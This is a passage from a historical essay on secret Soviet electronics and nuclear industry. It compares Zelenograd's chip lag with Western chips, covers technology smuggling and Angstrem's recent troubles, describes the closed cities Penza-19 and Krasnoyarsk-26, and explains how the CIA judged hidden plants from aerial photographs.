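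In 1964 Bukreev took the radio to a congress of radio engineers in the United States. Malashevich and Malashevich say it caused a world sensation and that newspapers asked how the Soviet Union had overtaken America. The Soviet Union also sold it for hard currency in France and Britain, and French shops still stocked it in the mid-1970s. According to the same article, Khrushchev took sets abroad as gifts for President Nasser of Egypt and Queen Elizabeth. He did visit Egypt in 1964, but his only trip to Britain was in 1956, before the radio existed, so the story is probably embellished.

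Even without the royal gift, the radio is hard to reconcile with the idea that Zelenograd did everything in secret. A foreign engineer could buy one, open it and study the work of a Zelenograd institute under a microscope. He would have found a hybrid circuit, which has thin films of metal and other materials laid down on a small base with separate transistors attached, rather than a true chip. Soviet engineers were good at hybrids in 1964 but noticeably behind in chips, so the radio may have given foreigners too favourable an impression of Soviet microelectronics. They also could not have learned from it what the other institutes were designing for the military.

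### Which secrets Zelenograd kept

The state tried to hide what Zelenograd's individual institutes were doing, especially for the armed forces. Lukin's summary of the decree leaves out the list of research projects, although he wrote it for his own use. The state did not try to keep the town's existence or location secret, and the radio and the university would have made it difficult to hide that the town worked on electronics.

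Output was probably the better-kept secret. Even decades later, Malashevich and Malashevich measure the Center's progress mainly by the number of chip types, with more than 200 in production by 1969 and 1,020 designed by 1975. They do not say how many chips Angstrem or Mikron made in a year or what share worked. A foreigner who saw the buildings from the Leningrad train could not have worked out either figure, even with a count of the staff.

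Zelenograd is therefore a poor precedent for an undeclared fab, whose owner would have to hide the plant or its purpose. It is more like a declared fab whose owner lies about its production.

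## Soviet chip production: output, lag and dependence on foreign technology

Zelenograd's engineers and American analysts disagreed about how far Soviet chips lagged. Malashevich and Malashevich put the town's designs between zero and three years behind the world's best from 1964 to 1980, and occasionally ahead. The CIA's studies of the 1970s and 1980s describe longer delays, poor yields and small volumes. Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides dated different events. A chip may reach its first customers a year or two after it first works in a laboratory, and factories may need several more years to produce it cheaply and in quantity.

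### Memory chips as a yardstick

Memory chips are the easiest to compare, because they all do the same job and makers describe them by the number of bits they store. A 4K chip holds 4,096 bits, and each later generation holds four times as many as the last. Malashevich and Malashevich compare Angstrem's memory chips with those of Intel, which they call the most successful chip company of the 1970s. CPU Shack's *The History of Angstrem Memory IC’s in the USSR*, a collector's account, covers the Soviet chips up to 1991. The American estimates come from two CIA studies that were secret at the time, *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) and *Advancing Soviet Technologies* (1987).

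| Capacity | Abroad | Angstrem | Soviet supply | Source on supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | Intel, 1974 | 1975 | Mass production from mid-1975 | CPU Shack |
| 16K | Intel, 1977 | Early 1978 | Adequate, of acceptable quality, in mid-1980 | CIA |
| 64K | Intel, 1979 | 1979 | Probably samples by the early 1980s; low yields in 1987 | CIA, CIA |
| 256K | In production by late 1984 | Work began in 1985 | Small experimental batches, 1986 to 1988 | CPU Shack |

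The engineers' claim is well supported for 4K chips. For 16K chips, more than two years passed between Angstrem's first chips and supplies that the CIA considered adequate. The engineers' date for 64K chips would have meant little to a customer, because Soviet plants still had low yields eight years later.

The CIA's 1985 study compared when each country first delivered similar civilian products, and put the Soviet lag in memory chips at three to five years. It added that the American lead would be at least several years longer if volume and quality were counted. The Soviet lag was around a year or less for a first sample, longer for first deliveries, and longest for mass production.

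Malashevich and Malashevich write that Angstrem put its 64K chip on the market in 1979. That is hard to reconcile with the CIA's view unless Angstrem sold the chip to only a few favoured customers. The CIA relied heavily on civilian products and Soviet catalogues, so it could have missed a chip that went only to the armed forces. But Intel no longer led the memory business by the late 1970s, so comparing Angstrem with Intel may understate Angstrem's lag.

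### From a sample to a product

A laboratory needs only a few working chips to announce a new design, so it can tolerate a yield of 1 per cent. A factory usually cannot. In the simple model used earlier, where yield = e^(−A × D), doubling the area of a chip squares its yield:

e^(−2A × D) = (e^(−A × D))²

If a chip doubles in area and the density of random defects stays the same, a yield of 60 per cent falls to 36 per cent, while a yield of 10 per cent falls to 1 per cent. Successive memory chips were generally larger, and they also had finer lines, which smaller specks of dust could break. A dirty plant could therefore keep up with a clean one for several generations and then drop out quickly, even if its engineers were as able as before.

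Angstrem's first 256K chips had a yield that CPU Shack calls depressingly low, and the plant marked them with letters meaning "experimental batch". At an East German exhibition in Moscow in autumn 1988, the East German leader, Erich Honecker, gave Mikhail Gorbachev a chip with four times that capacity. Around the same time, Soviet officials decided to use East German dies (unpackaged chips) in the Soviet 256K product. A foreigner who bought one could therefore have mistaken an East German die for a Soviet one. The CIA may have overestimated Soviet progress even earlier, because its 1987 study reported that the Soviet Union had begun initial series production of 256K memories.

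Some of the plants' difficulties were also visible in the finished chips. Angstrem made a reprogrammable memory, the K573RF3, that often came out with several bad cells. The plant blocked off the damaged part and sold the chips under other part numbers, with half or a quarter of the full capacity. Intel did the same with one of its early memories, but someone with a large enough sample of Angstrem's chips could have estimated how many worked at full capacity. The K573RF3 could also be rewritten only 10 times, compared with about 1,000 for early Intel equivalents.

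In its 1985 study, the CIA similarly took the many Soviet bit slices, simple chips that are combined to form a processor, as a sign of weak production. A single-chip processor is smaller, cheaper and more reliable, but harder to manufacture. Soviet designers often used bit slices even in types of circuit where Western makers found them inefficient.

### Volume, yield and the military share

The Soviet Union made about 45 million true chips and 40 million hybrid circuits in 1972, according to the CIA's *Progress in the Production of Semiconductors in the USSR and Eastern Europe* (1974). The CIA added up estimates for individual factories but had almost no information on yield, and it suspected that only a fraction of the total was usable. The report cites a computer factory that had to strip three unfinished machines for parts to get one working properly.

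All civilian users together needed at most 8 million circuits that year, about a tenth of estimated output. CIA analysts thought military demand was probably small too, because some fairly new military equipment still contained separate transistors and even vacuum tubes. They therefore read the surplus as a sign of unusable chips. This reasoning depends on how well they knew Soviet weapons. By 1987 the agency described the industry as specialising in military chips, but it gave no percentage for the military share.

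Data on computer installations give little indication of the military share. The CIA's *Production of Computers in the USSR* (1971) lists 1,220 known installations, of which only 2 per cent belonged to military organisations. The analysts thought secrecy had made this figure too low.

In 1983, companies outside the communist world shipped more than 60 million microprocessors, the chips that do a computer's calculations. The CIA suspected from fragmentary information that Soviet production was about 100 to 1,000 times smaller, which would mean roughly 60,000 to 600,000.

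The 1987 study cites an estimate that the Soviet industry could have made more than ten times as many chips in its existing floor space with American processes and equipment, so lack of space was not the main reason for its low output. Poor yield could account for much of the gap. In the model above, an average of 2.3 extra fatal defects per chip would cut yield tenfold. Slower machines and smaller wafers may explain the rest. An analyst who measured the buildings from above and assumed American productivity would have overestimated Soviet output by a factor of ten.

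The armed forces suffered less from this than other users. According to the 1987 study, Soviet weapon designers often used new circuits still in prototype production, while American designers usually waited for full-scale production. A few hundred good chips from a Soviet pilot line could therefore go straight into a missile or radar. The evidence was thin, however. Two years earlier the CIA had found many reports of military interest in microprocessors but could not name one Soviet weapon that contained them.

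### How routine work crowded out development

Malashevich and Malashevich write that the Soviet lag began to grow steadily in about 1980. They blame mass production at Zelenograd's pilot plants, which had to take it on because the state couldn't afford enough large factories.

Routine production and development compete for the same furnaces. To develop a process, engineers change one setting at a time, run wafers through and study the results before trying again. This spoils many wafers and leaves machines idle, while a production manager wants the settings left alone and every machine full. Once a pilot plant has a monthly quota, each experiment reduces the output that the ministry has already promised to someone, and managers who miss a quota lose their bonuses. The next process then arrives late, the large factories receive an older one, and their low yields create more demand for chips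 from the pilot plants.

The CIA's account of Soviet management supports this explanation, although it is also convenient for people who worked at Angstrem because it blames ministries and budgets. The 1987 study found that enterprise directors preferred long production runs and few changes because their rewards depended on quantity. The 1985 study adds that institutes sometimes produced designs that a factory could not make without reworking them. More factories would have relieved the pilot plants but would not have solved this design problem.

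### Copying and the lag

In 1967 the Soviet government decided to base its next computers on an American design, IBM's System/360, because planners hoped to run IBM's programs, then the largest collection in the world. But copying the machines took longer than IBM had taken to develop them, and most of the Soviet models did not appear in public until 1973.

Many Soviet microprocessors followed American ones as well. The CIA's 1985 study matched them by date:

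| American chip | Year | Soviet counterpart | Year | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 3002 | 1974 | K589 | 1977 | 3 |
| Intel 8080A | 1973 | K580 | 1978 | 5 |
| General Instruments CP-1600 | 1975 | K581 | 1979 | 4 |
| Texas Instruments SBP-0400 | 1975 | K582 | 1979 | 4 |
| AMD 2901 | 1975 | K1804 | 1981 | 6 |
| Motorola 10800 | 1975 | K1800 | 1982 | 7 |
| Intel 8086 | 1977 | K1810 | 1983 | 6 |

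The lag looks longer for the later copies, but seven chips are too few to prove a trend, and some were probably more urgent to copy than others.

To copy a chip, engineers open the package, photograph the circuit layer by layer and redraw it. The photographs do not show the furnace temperatures, the purity of the acids or the dozens of small adjustments that gave the original maker a good yield. Malashevich and Malashevich say that exact copies were impossible because Soviet materials and equipment differed. Engineers had to adapt the design or build their own circuit that did the same job.

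The CIA estimated that adapting an American chip and bringing it to pilot production took at least a little over three years. A country that starts copying each chip when it goes on sale therefore stays about three years behind. Memory capacity quadrupled roughly every three years, so this delay alone put copiers a full generation behind. Working faster can shorten the delay but not eliminate it, because copying cannot begin until there is an original. Copiers also miss the failed experiments that taught the original designers what to try next.

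Angstrem's first memory chips seem to contradict this minimum, since they followed Intel's by about a year. The Soviet dates may refer to samples made before pilot production, or the designers may have worked from early descriptions of the American chips. Angstrem's 16K memory looks more like an adaptation of its American prototype, made by Mostek, than a direct copy, because the first versions came in a wider package that the plant only later narrowed to match.

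Soviet engineers could also design their own chips. An American company that examined a K587 processor in 1978 found signs of original work, and in 1979 Angstrem's institute designed a 16-bit computer on a single chip, the K1801VE1. A state commission concluded that nothing abroad matched it. Even so, Angstrem's original work ended up supporting a foreign standard, and it became known for processors compatible with the LSI-11, a small computer from the American company DEC.

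Malashevich and Malashevich tell a story in which the director of Zelenograd's molecular electronics institute took some chips to Motorola in the early 1970s. Motorola's experts found that the layout was identical to their own but that the Soviet chips ran faster. If the story is accurate, the institute could make excellent copies. But the director presumably chose good samples, and a few fast chips don't show what the yield was.

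### The embargo and ways round it

CoCom's restrictions covered measuring instruments, materials and precision machines as well as chips. Malashevich and Malashevich recall a control list of 250 pages. They concede that Soviet intelligence obtained some restricted equipment and documents, but say these were few and useful mainly for study. That may be an underestimate, since the CIA found in a 1974 paper that illicitly acquired Western machines made up a large part of the communist countries' capacity for testing chips.

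The embargo also had gaps. By 1974 France had supplied Poland with everything it needed to make chips. In 1976 a Japanese company handed over a factory in Yerevan, in Soviet Armenia, that made plated-wire memory, an older technology that stored data on magnetically coated wires. The company stopped making such memory itself the same year. The plant could make 120 million bits a year but produced fewer than 8 million in its first 18 months, under 5 per cent of capacity. According to the CIA's information, the Japanese machines worked but the Soviet base metals were of too low a quality.

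The Soviet State Committee for Science and Technology gave out scarce foreign currency for legal purchases of technology and asked the intelligence services to get what it could not buy, according to the CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982). The Military-Industrial Commission, which oversaw weapons production, approved lists of what the defence ministries requested. *Moscow’s Technology Parasites*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the ministries then had to account for how well they were absorbing what they received. The KGB and military intelligence obtained about 70 per cent of the most significant military-related items.

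The KGB set up Directorate T for this work in 1970, according to *Farewell Dossier* (Oleson, 2024). Its collecting arm was called Line X. American officials only suspected the scale of the effort until 1981, when a KGB colonel, Vladimir Vetrov, began working for French intelligence under the code name Farewell. He photographed and handed over 4,000 documents, according to *Duping the Soviets* (Weiss, 1996), and President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him that summer.

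The most useful part of the documents, after the names of agents, was the list of technology the KGB planned to acquire over the next few years, according to Nextgov's *Tech sabotage during the Cold War* (2004), an account by a former White House colleague of Weiss. Weiss proposed supplying the Soviet buyers with doctored goods. Historians dispute the most famous result claimed for this plan, an explosion on a Siberian gas pipeline. Still, a buyer who depends on smuggled equipment has to worry that the supplier may have tampered with it.

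Soviet efforts to buy foreign technology pointed to problems in chip production long before Vetrov. In 1971 the CIA noted repeated Soviet attempts to buy complete chip factories and concluded that the country could not make enough chips for a modern computer industry. Trying to buy a whole factory suggests trouble with the production process, whereas a designer may want a single chip only to study it. In 1974 CIA analysts doubted East German claims to be making advanced production machinery, partly because East Germany was trying to buy many of the same machines abroad. By 1982 the CIA expected Soviet buyers to seek entire production processes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982).

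Requests for foreign equipment can be misleading evidence of Soviet capability. A ministry may order a foreign machine because it is better than a domestic one that works, and the requests leave out whatever the country has already mastered. Still, factories that did not disclose their yields at home could reveal them indirectly by asking for better equipment.

### Weighing the causes

Secrecy, central planning and the embargo were all in force in 1975, when Angstrem was a year behind Intel. They can explain the widening gap only if each did more harm as chips became more complex. This is likely, because every generation of chips needed more specialised machines, purer materials and closer cooperation.

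The CIA's 1985 study lists secrecy among the main causes of the Soviet lag. Soviet institutions compartmentalised information so strictly that engineers repeated work others had already done. Classified projects were probably also short of experienced programmers with clearance. Asia Times blames secrecy, purges of Jewish specialists and the lack of Western know-how for a lag of seven to ten years by the late 1980s. Secrecy was less of a problem in Zelenograd, where suppliers were nearby, than in most places. It probably did more harm between ministries, and between chipmakers and the users of their chips.

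There is more direct evidence that planning was at fault. Planning explains the quotas in the pilot plants, the poor metals at Yerevan and the 30 ministries that, by the CIA's count, were involved in personal computers. Soviet customers generally accepted what they were sent, so a factory could meet its plan with chips that a Western buyer would have returned.

Weak civilian demand was partly a result of planning. The Soviet Union made about 800 computers in 1970, compared with 16,000 in the United States. Users wanted more computers than they could get, but they had no way to place orders that would pay for new plants. American manufacturers learned much of what they knew about defects by making millions of chips. Soviet plants made too few to learn as much, which kept their yields down.

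The embargo clearly hurt an industry that needed foreign machines, but in Yerevan even the legal purchase of a complete factory failed. East Germany, which also faced the embargo and central planning, supplied the dies that Angstrem could not make, though it too relied heavily on smuggled technology. Planning, including the failure to build enough large factories, therefore looks like the main cause, and the embargo made the damage much harder to repair. Secrecy made both problems worse, but nothing in the CIA's studies suggests that ending secrecy alone would have raised yields.

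### Angstrem and Mikron in 2025 and 2026

Both plants outlived the Soviet Union. Angstrem had sales of 4.1 billion roubles ($56 million) in 2025 and lost 207 million roubles, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s Largest Chip Maker Posts 98% Profit Collapse* (2026). It owes the state development corporation VEB.RF 236 billion roubles, more than 57 times its annual sales.

Angstrem's debt comes from another attempt to buy chipmaking technology abroad. In 2008 the company guaranteed a loan of 815 million euros for a plant to make chips with features of 110 to 130 nanometres (0.11 to 0.13 micrometres), a level the leading companies had reached around 2001. The project failed, and claims against Angstrem grew to 1.3 billion euros. In February 2026 a court approved an 18-month rescue plan that includes closing unprofitable production lines.

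The older Angstrem plant still uses 100 mm and 150 mm wafers and can process about 80,000 a year, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Drones Damage Main Workshop of Russian Angstrom Microelectronics Manufacturer*. Depending on the mix of sizes, that is 1.1 to 2.6 times as much silicon as the Toshiba line at Wuxi was built to process in 1982. The plant's equipment is largely Western, and more than 90 per cent of its output goes to Russia's defence industry.

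US sanctions imposed on Angstrem and Mikron in 2022 have made the old dependence on foreign machines obvious. Construction of a third production building at the Angstrem site, for 28-nanometre chips on 300-millimetre wafers, began in 2021. The building looks almost finished from outside, but tender documents show that much of the interior is still under construction. Russia cannot buy the lithography machines it needs and is still testing Chinese alternatives, so Militarnyi expects production no earlier than 2030 to 2035. The government offered 5.7 billion roubles for developing domestic equipment to make chips of 65 to 130 nanometres. Only one organisation, the Zelenograd Nanotechnology Centre, came forward, according to the trade site russianelectronics.ru.

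Ukraine has attacked Zelenograd at least twice. After the drone raid of 28 May 2025, Ukraine's General Staff reported hits near Angstrem, according to Ukrinform's *Ukrainian General Staff confirms strikes on Russian defense industry facilities*. Russian officials said drones had caused no serious damage in the town. In *Russia’s Silicon Valley Targeted in Major Ukrainian Drone Assault* (2025), The Moscow Times said it could not verify a Ukrainian official's claim of successful hits.

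The attack of 17 May 2026 left clearer evidence of damage. Satellite images showed a damaged roof and signs of fire at Angstrem's main workshop, and Ukrainian analysts who studied them also reported serious damage to the water treatment unit. Chip plants rinse wafers in extremely pure water, so losing this unit could stop production even if the clean room were undamaged. The images could not show how many wafers the plant lost or how soon it would recover.

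Mikron makes chips with features down to 90 nanometres, including those for bank cards and transport tickets. Charter97 (2025) reported that drones attacked it too on 28 May 2025, but the Ukrainian General Staff named Angstrem, not Mikron, in its account of that night.

Neither plant has ended Russian weapons' dependence on foreign parts. On 14 May 2026 a Kh-101 cruise missile destroyed an apartment building in Kyiv and killed 24 people. The missile, built that spring, contained components that had reached Russia despite sanctions, according to Euromaidan Press (2026).

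## The strictly closed nuclear cities and their electronics

The Soviet nuclear weapons programme ran ten cities that were closed in the strict sense, and two of them did a good deal of electronics work. They are a closer precedent for an electronics industry behind a fence than Zelenograd, which seems never to have had one. Penza-19 made electronic parts for warheads, while Krasnoyarsk-26 made plutonium inside a mountain and also built communications satellites. *New Perspectives on Russia's Ten Secret Cities* (Bukharin, Cochran and Norris, 1999) puts the population of the ten at about 750,000, of whom some 130,000 worked at nuclear plants.

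### Behind the fence

Siddiqi argues that the closed cities borrowed their physical isolation and evasive official language from the Gulag, the Soviet system of prison camps. They also used its prisoners as builders. Bukharin writes in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* that at least 15 camps, holding about 100,000 people, supplied labor for nuclear sites. More than 27,000 prisoners were working at Krasnoyarsk-26 in 1953. To keep freed prisoners from talking, the security police avoided sending anyone with less than three years left to serve. When construction ended, they moved the prisoners to the remote camps of Vorkuta and, after release, to the far north or Central Asia. Soldiers who had worked on the sites signed a promise of silence for 25 years.

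A double fence ran around each city, and the plants inside had two or three more of their own. In a zone beyond the outer fence, residents needed permits and outsiders could not stay the night or pick mushrooms. New arrivals in the city promised in writing not to name the nearby towns, rivers or lakes. Censors read all letters, and residents could not make private telephone calls outside the city. At first people could leave only on business or, rarely, for medical treatment or a family emergency. By 1954 directors could let selected workers go away on holiday, but those who agreed to stay received a bonus of half a month's pay. From 1957 every resident had a pass to leave for the day.

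A decree of March 1954 gave five of the cities proper names, including Zheleznogorsk, but documents that were not secret referred to each city by the name of a larger town and a number. Zheleznogorsk, for example, was Krasnoyarsk-26. The government did not officially acknowledge the ten cities until 1992, and few maps showed Zheleznogorsk even in July 2002, as Digges (2002) noted in *Zheleznogorsk and neighbouring cities fail to find common language*.

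In return, residents lived well by Soviet standards. At one point people in Chelyabinsk-65, the plutonium city in the Urals, owned between two and twenty times as many cars and appliances as the average Soviet citizen, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. They voted to keep the city closed in polls in 1989 and 1999. By then supplies had become much worse, but Bukharin and colleagues report that residents of the closed cities saw the fence as protection against crime. Educated staff at Base 083 in Guizhou, who had no such privileges, went home as soon as the reforms allowed. Bukharin attributes much of the Soviet residents' silence to fear of punishment, especially under Stalin, and some of it to patriotism, so good supplies cannot be the whole reason they kept the secrets.

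### Penza-19

The Soviet government founded Penza-19, now Zarechny, in July 1954, just east of the city of Penza, for the serial production of electronic and automatic warhead parts. Construction began in April 1955, and the factory made its first products in 1958. In the 1990s the plant, by then called Start, was making detonation systems, which set off a warhead's explosives, and permissive action links, which are coded locks that prevent unauthorized arming of a weapon. The town also had a research institute that designed electronic security equipment. About 10,000 of the town's 64,000 people worked at Start in the late 1990s. Military orders had almost stopped by then, so the plant's Soviet-era workforce may well have been larger.

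According to Bukharin, American intelligence had identified the plant by 1965, at most seven years after its first output and 27 years before the government acknowledged the city. But what the Americans knew about the plant's work may have been out of date. Bukharin describes it as a component factory in 1965, whereas NTI's *Start Production Association (PO Start)* dates the start of warhead assembly there to 1963.

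A group of buildings behind earth banks, visible in satellite photographs about two kilometres south of the town, probably gave Penza-19 away. The banks are there to contain blast, and Bukharin and colleagues presume that workers handled high explosives inside. An ordinary electronics workshop has no such banks. Plants in Moscow, Novosibirsk and other large cities also made non-nuclear warhead parts, but they were not inside closed cities, and Bukharin doubts that the CIA knew about them in the 1960s. If he is right, the Penza-19 factory was easier to find than those plants. However, his evidence is that they do not appear in the declassified record, and some of the CIA's files may still be secret.

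### Krasnoyarsk-26

Krasnoyarsk-26 dates from 1950 and lies on the Yenisei river in Siberia, about 50 kilometres from Krasnoyarsk. Its builders put three plutonium reactors and a plutonium extraction plant 200 to 250 metres underground. This was meant to make them invulnerable to air attack, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Rosatom expands fuel reprocessing complex*. The first reactor started in 1958 and the last stopped in 2010. PBS cites estimates that the site produced more than 45 tons of weapons-grade plutonium. In the late 1990s, about 8,000 people worked at the nuclear complex and several thousand more at the satellite maker, the Production Association of Applied Mechanics.

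The CIA heard of the site within about a year of its founding. Early in 1951, Lowenhaupt recalls in *Mission to Birch Woods*, a defector code-named Icarus reported that a Soviet uranium company in East Germany had sent many trainloads of mining equipment to Krasnoyarsk. Icarus concluded that the new enterprise was a uranium mine, but the equipment was more likely for digging the tunnels. Soviet officials then drew attention to the area by trying to hide it. By 1952 the interior ministry's published annual list no longer included any administrative centre in the area, as anyone could see by comparing it with an older edition.

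Photographs from a drifting balloon, recovered early in 1957, showed a new city and what still looked like a vast mining enterprise. That year the CIA also debriefed someone who had been at the site and described eight watchtowers and an entirely underground plant. *CIA Debriefed Soviet H-Bomb Eye-Witness in 1957* (Burr, 2018) reports that a regulation forbade the guards to speculate about the plant's purpose, but that some people there were convinced it involved atomic energy. By 1965 American intelligence had correctly identified all the Soviet plutonium and enriched uranium centres, including this one. The plant's function thus stayed at least partly hidden for 7 to 15 years, several times longer than its existence did.

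The satellite maker may have kept its work secret for longer. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Dodonovo Atomic Energy Complex* (1970) describes two walled factory areas near the main housing district, under the heading "unidentified industry". Dodonovo was the American name for Krasnoyarsk-26, after an old village there. The analysts listed 38 items, including engineering buildings, fabrication halls and a large hall with a high roof, and watched railway wagons come and go. The buildings resembled those of any machine-building works, and the analysts could not tell what went on inside.

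The satellites may have been made in the two walled areas. The size and layout fit, but nothing in the document confirms it. The Moscow Times' *Russia Just Can't Close This Once-Closed City* places satellite assembly underground, but Bukharin and colleagues, who describe the tunnels in more detail, mention only reactors, the extraction plant, laboratories and stores. Twenty years after the city's founding, American analysts could count the buildings of a large factory there but did not know what it made.

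### No chip fab on record

Bukharin and colleagues name no chip fab in any of the ten nuclear cities. They would probably have mentioned one, because their lists of what the plants made include even car batteries, plastic pipes and reconditioned trams. They did not survey the thirty or so other closed cities, so the question remains open for those.

The nuclear cities came closest to making chips when they were looking for civilian work. A 1988 conversion programme included microelectronics among its eight fields and planned for the plants to enter commercial markets in 1992 and 1993. It failed, and Bukharin and colleagues blame too little investment, managers who did not understand markets, secrecy and high costs. In the late 1990s, the main civilian project at Krasnoyarsk-26 was a plant for electronic-grade silicon.

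One likely reason for the absence of fabs is that warhead parts had a single customer. The defence ministry's nuclear directorate kept its own representatives in the factories to check quality, so hardly anyone else needed to visit or know what the factories made. A chip factory, by contrast, supplies makers of computers, radios, missiles and much else, whose engineers need specifications, samples and help when a circuit fails.

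A large fab serving only warheads would also have stood idle most of the time, because warheads needed few chips. Bukharin and colleagues estimate that the Soviet Union built or rebuilt 2,000 to 3,000 warheads a year around 1990. If each had used 100 chips (a guess), the programme would have needed at most 300,000 a year, less than 1 per cent of the 45 million that the CIA thought Soviet factories made in 1972.

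The Avangard warhead plant in Arzamas-16 could rely on outside suppliers more easily than a chip plant could. In its early years it took metal casings, uranium parts, explosives and automatic devices from half a dozen factories elsewhere. Couriers and guarded trains could handle these deliveries because the plant was designed to assemble only two or three bombs a month, by hand, whereas a chip plant uses up acids, gases and masks every day.

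The absence of a fab may also reflect a division of work between ministries rather than a judgement that closed cities were unsuited to making chips. The nuclear ministry ran these cities, while the electronics ministry ran the chip industry and had Zelenograd. Mass production was later possible in at least one closed city. From the mid-1990s, Krasnoyarsk-45, a uranium enrichment city, made 25 million audio and 30 million video cassettes a year on German equipment and exported a third of them. However, cassettes are far easier to make than chips, and by then the city could deal openly with foreign suppliers and customers.

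### What closure cost

Bukharin gives no rouble total for the cost of secrecy, which would be hard to separate from the cost of the bomb itself, but some of the damage is clear. Secrecy was the main reason why the first plutonium plant was built beside Lake Kyzyltash in the Urals. The original site would have needed cooling towers, and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, warned in November 1945 that their steam would reveal the plant. Lake Kyzyltash could cool the reactors without steam, but it was also the source of the Techa river, into which the plant discharged 78 million cubic metres of radioactive waste by 1956. Secrecy therefore put the plant upstream of the villages that the waste harmed, though it did not require the managers to dump waste in the river.

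Mikhail Gladyshev, who ran the plutonium purification shop at one of the plants, wrote that the security regime bordered on insanity and often threatened workers' safety. Staff sent boxes of plutonium paste to the next plant without knowing how much was in them. Even when Gladyshev became chief engineer, only the director knew the production plans.

The state also gave up commercial rewards to protect a secret. By the early 1960s Soviet engineers were enriching uranium with centrifuges, which use far less electricity than the older gaseous diffusion method. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian who had worked on the Soviet project, went home and patented a centrifuge in the West. The Soviet chief designer considered this plagiarism, but his superiors decided to say nothing, because a protest would have revealed that the Soviet Union was using centrifuges. The concealment worked. In 1964, the year the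 Soviets completed a full industrial centrifuge plant, an American estimate still judged significant Soviet production by centrifuge unlikely. The designer said the Soviet Union had lost the patent in exchange for keeping the secret for more than thirty years.

Secrecy also created what Siddiqi calls a "parasitic bureaucracy" across Soviet institutions, made up of offices and paperwork that had no other reason to exist.

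Closed cities were also hard to wind down. President Yeltsin said before a visit to Krasnoyarsk-26 that it must close, then changed his mind when he got there. After 1993 the last reactor mainly supplied heat and electricity, but it kept producing plutonium that Russia had agreed not to use in weapons. Any remote town with one employer might have been hard to wind down, even if it wasn't closed.

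### Science cities after the Soviet Union

Some of the investment paid off locally. In *The Long-Run Effects of R&D Place-Based Policies*, Schweiger, Stepanov and Zacchia (2022) compared Soviet science cities, towns where the state had concentrated research and development, as they are today with places that had been similar when the state established them. In a 2020 version of the study, Schweiger and colleagues add that the two groups had been developing in similar ways beforehand. As in the Third Front, planners had chosen the sites largely for military and strategic reasons. This makes the comparison fairer, unless the planners also took into account advantages that the data do not record.

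The science cities now have more highly skilled workers, are more innovative and productive, and pay higher salaries. The economists measured skill by the share of residents with a graduate or postgraduate qualification, and innovation by patent applications. State support fell sharply after 1991, but 14 of the towns began to receive some again in the 2000s. CEPR's *Long-run effects of R&D place-based policies* explains that the economists analysed these towns separately to avoid attributing the effects of present subsidies to the Soviet past. They conclude that skilled people stayed on and that their concentration in one place made each more productive. Differences in public spending do not account for the results.

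The evidence on the science cities, like Fan and Zou's work on the Third Front, shows what the chosen places gained but not whether the country as a whole benefited. It also does not show that closure helped, because many science cities were never fenced. Economists would have to compare the fenced cities with the open ones to find out.

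## How American intelligence found and judged the hidden plants

By 1965 American intelligence knew which closed Soviet cities made plutonium, but in 1970 its analysts still could not tell what two large walled factories at Krasnoyarsk-26 made. They had the same trouble in China, where they could find a new factory from the air, sometimes before it was finished, but usually needed an informant, a publication or a distinctive outdoor structure to learn what it made. Output was even harder to estimate, and their figures for electronics relied heavily on what the governments had published.

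### Reading a factory from the air

After the Great Leap Forward collapsed in 1961, China stopped publishing useful industrial statistics and showed foreign visitors little besides model communes and dams. It refused to let foreign suppliers install their equipment or know where it was going, and often lost the guarantee as a result. Analysts turned to photographs from U-2s, high-altitude American spy planes that Nationalist Chinese pilots from Taiwan flew over the mainland. *Chinese Industry from the Air* (Tomlinson 1967) explained the method in a then-secret CIA journal.

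A good U-2 photograph let an interpreter measure the sides of a building to within 5 feet (1.5 metres) and its height to within 10 feet. Interpreters could follow the construction of a new plant from the clearing of the ground to the building of its access road, railway spur, security fence and offices. They learned much less when managers re-equipped an existing building, because the only clue might be some materials or machinery lying nearby.

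Some plants were easy to identify. A steelworks has blast furnaces and coke ovens, an oil plant has a field of tanks, and even a beginner could pick out a modern aluminium plant by its long halls and transformer station. Copper refineries and most chemical plants took training and a careful search. A few industries could not be recognised from outside. Tomlinson gave the example of titanium, where two of the leading American plants occupied old steelworks whose exteriors had not changed, so an interpreter would probably have called them steel mills.

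Analysts could estimate a plant's output only if something visible had a fixed link to the amount produced. In aluminium plants, each square yard of floor in the halls where electric current separates the metal corresponds to about a ton a year. The plant at Fushun, in the north-east, had about 80,000 square yards, so its capacity was about 80,000 tons a year. This roughly fitted an earlier report that planners had intended 100,000.

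For steel, interpreters needed collateral information, meaning information from sources other than photographs. At Wuhan they could see three blast furnaces but could not measure them precisely. Other sources gave the furnaces' volumes and a total capacity of 2.5 million tons of pig iron a year. Judging from the photographs, the plant seemed to have run at a high rate throughout 1966, and Tomlinson put its output that year at about 2 million tons.

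Much of this collateral information was old. It came from Japanese, Nationalist and American records of plants that existed before 1949, and from the Communist government's own reports, which were mostly reliable until 1959. It was little help with factories that China built in empty valleys after 1964.

The method works poorly for chips. Of two plants with the same floor space, one can make twenty times as many working chips as the other, as the earlier yield example showed. Tomlinson had a milder form of this problem with cement, because a plant that makes better cement makes less of it and photographs do not show quality. He also used smoke and railway wagons as signs of activity, but wagons would be a poor guide to chip output. The line at Wuxi was designed to make 26 million chips a year, which would have fitted into one wagon if each packaged chip weighed a gram.

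Tomlinson's examples include no electronics factories, but this does not show that interpreters had failed to find them, or that colleagues who worked on military targets could not identify them. He was writing for economists and chose industries that were easy to photograph and important to the economy as a whole. Most of the Third Front electronics plants were also only just under way in 1967. Yongguang, for example, had received its first recruits the year before. Interpreters may still have had no dependable way to recognise an electronics factory.

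### From "fabrication plant" to a named product

Declassified reports on individual sites show how much interpreters could learn from photographs. In April 1965, after reports of unidentified construction near Peng Hsien in Sichuan, they searched everything within 25 miles of the city, an area of nearly 2,000 square miles but only about a hundredth of the province. The CIA's *Construction Activity Peng Hsien, Communist China* (1965) describes a new plant on land that was still farmland when an earlier mission photographed it. The interpreters identified two probable machine shops and an assembly building. They called the plant's function unknown, although it looked like some sort of light fabrication.

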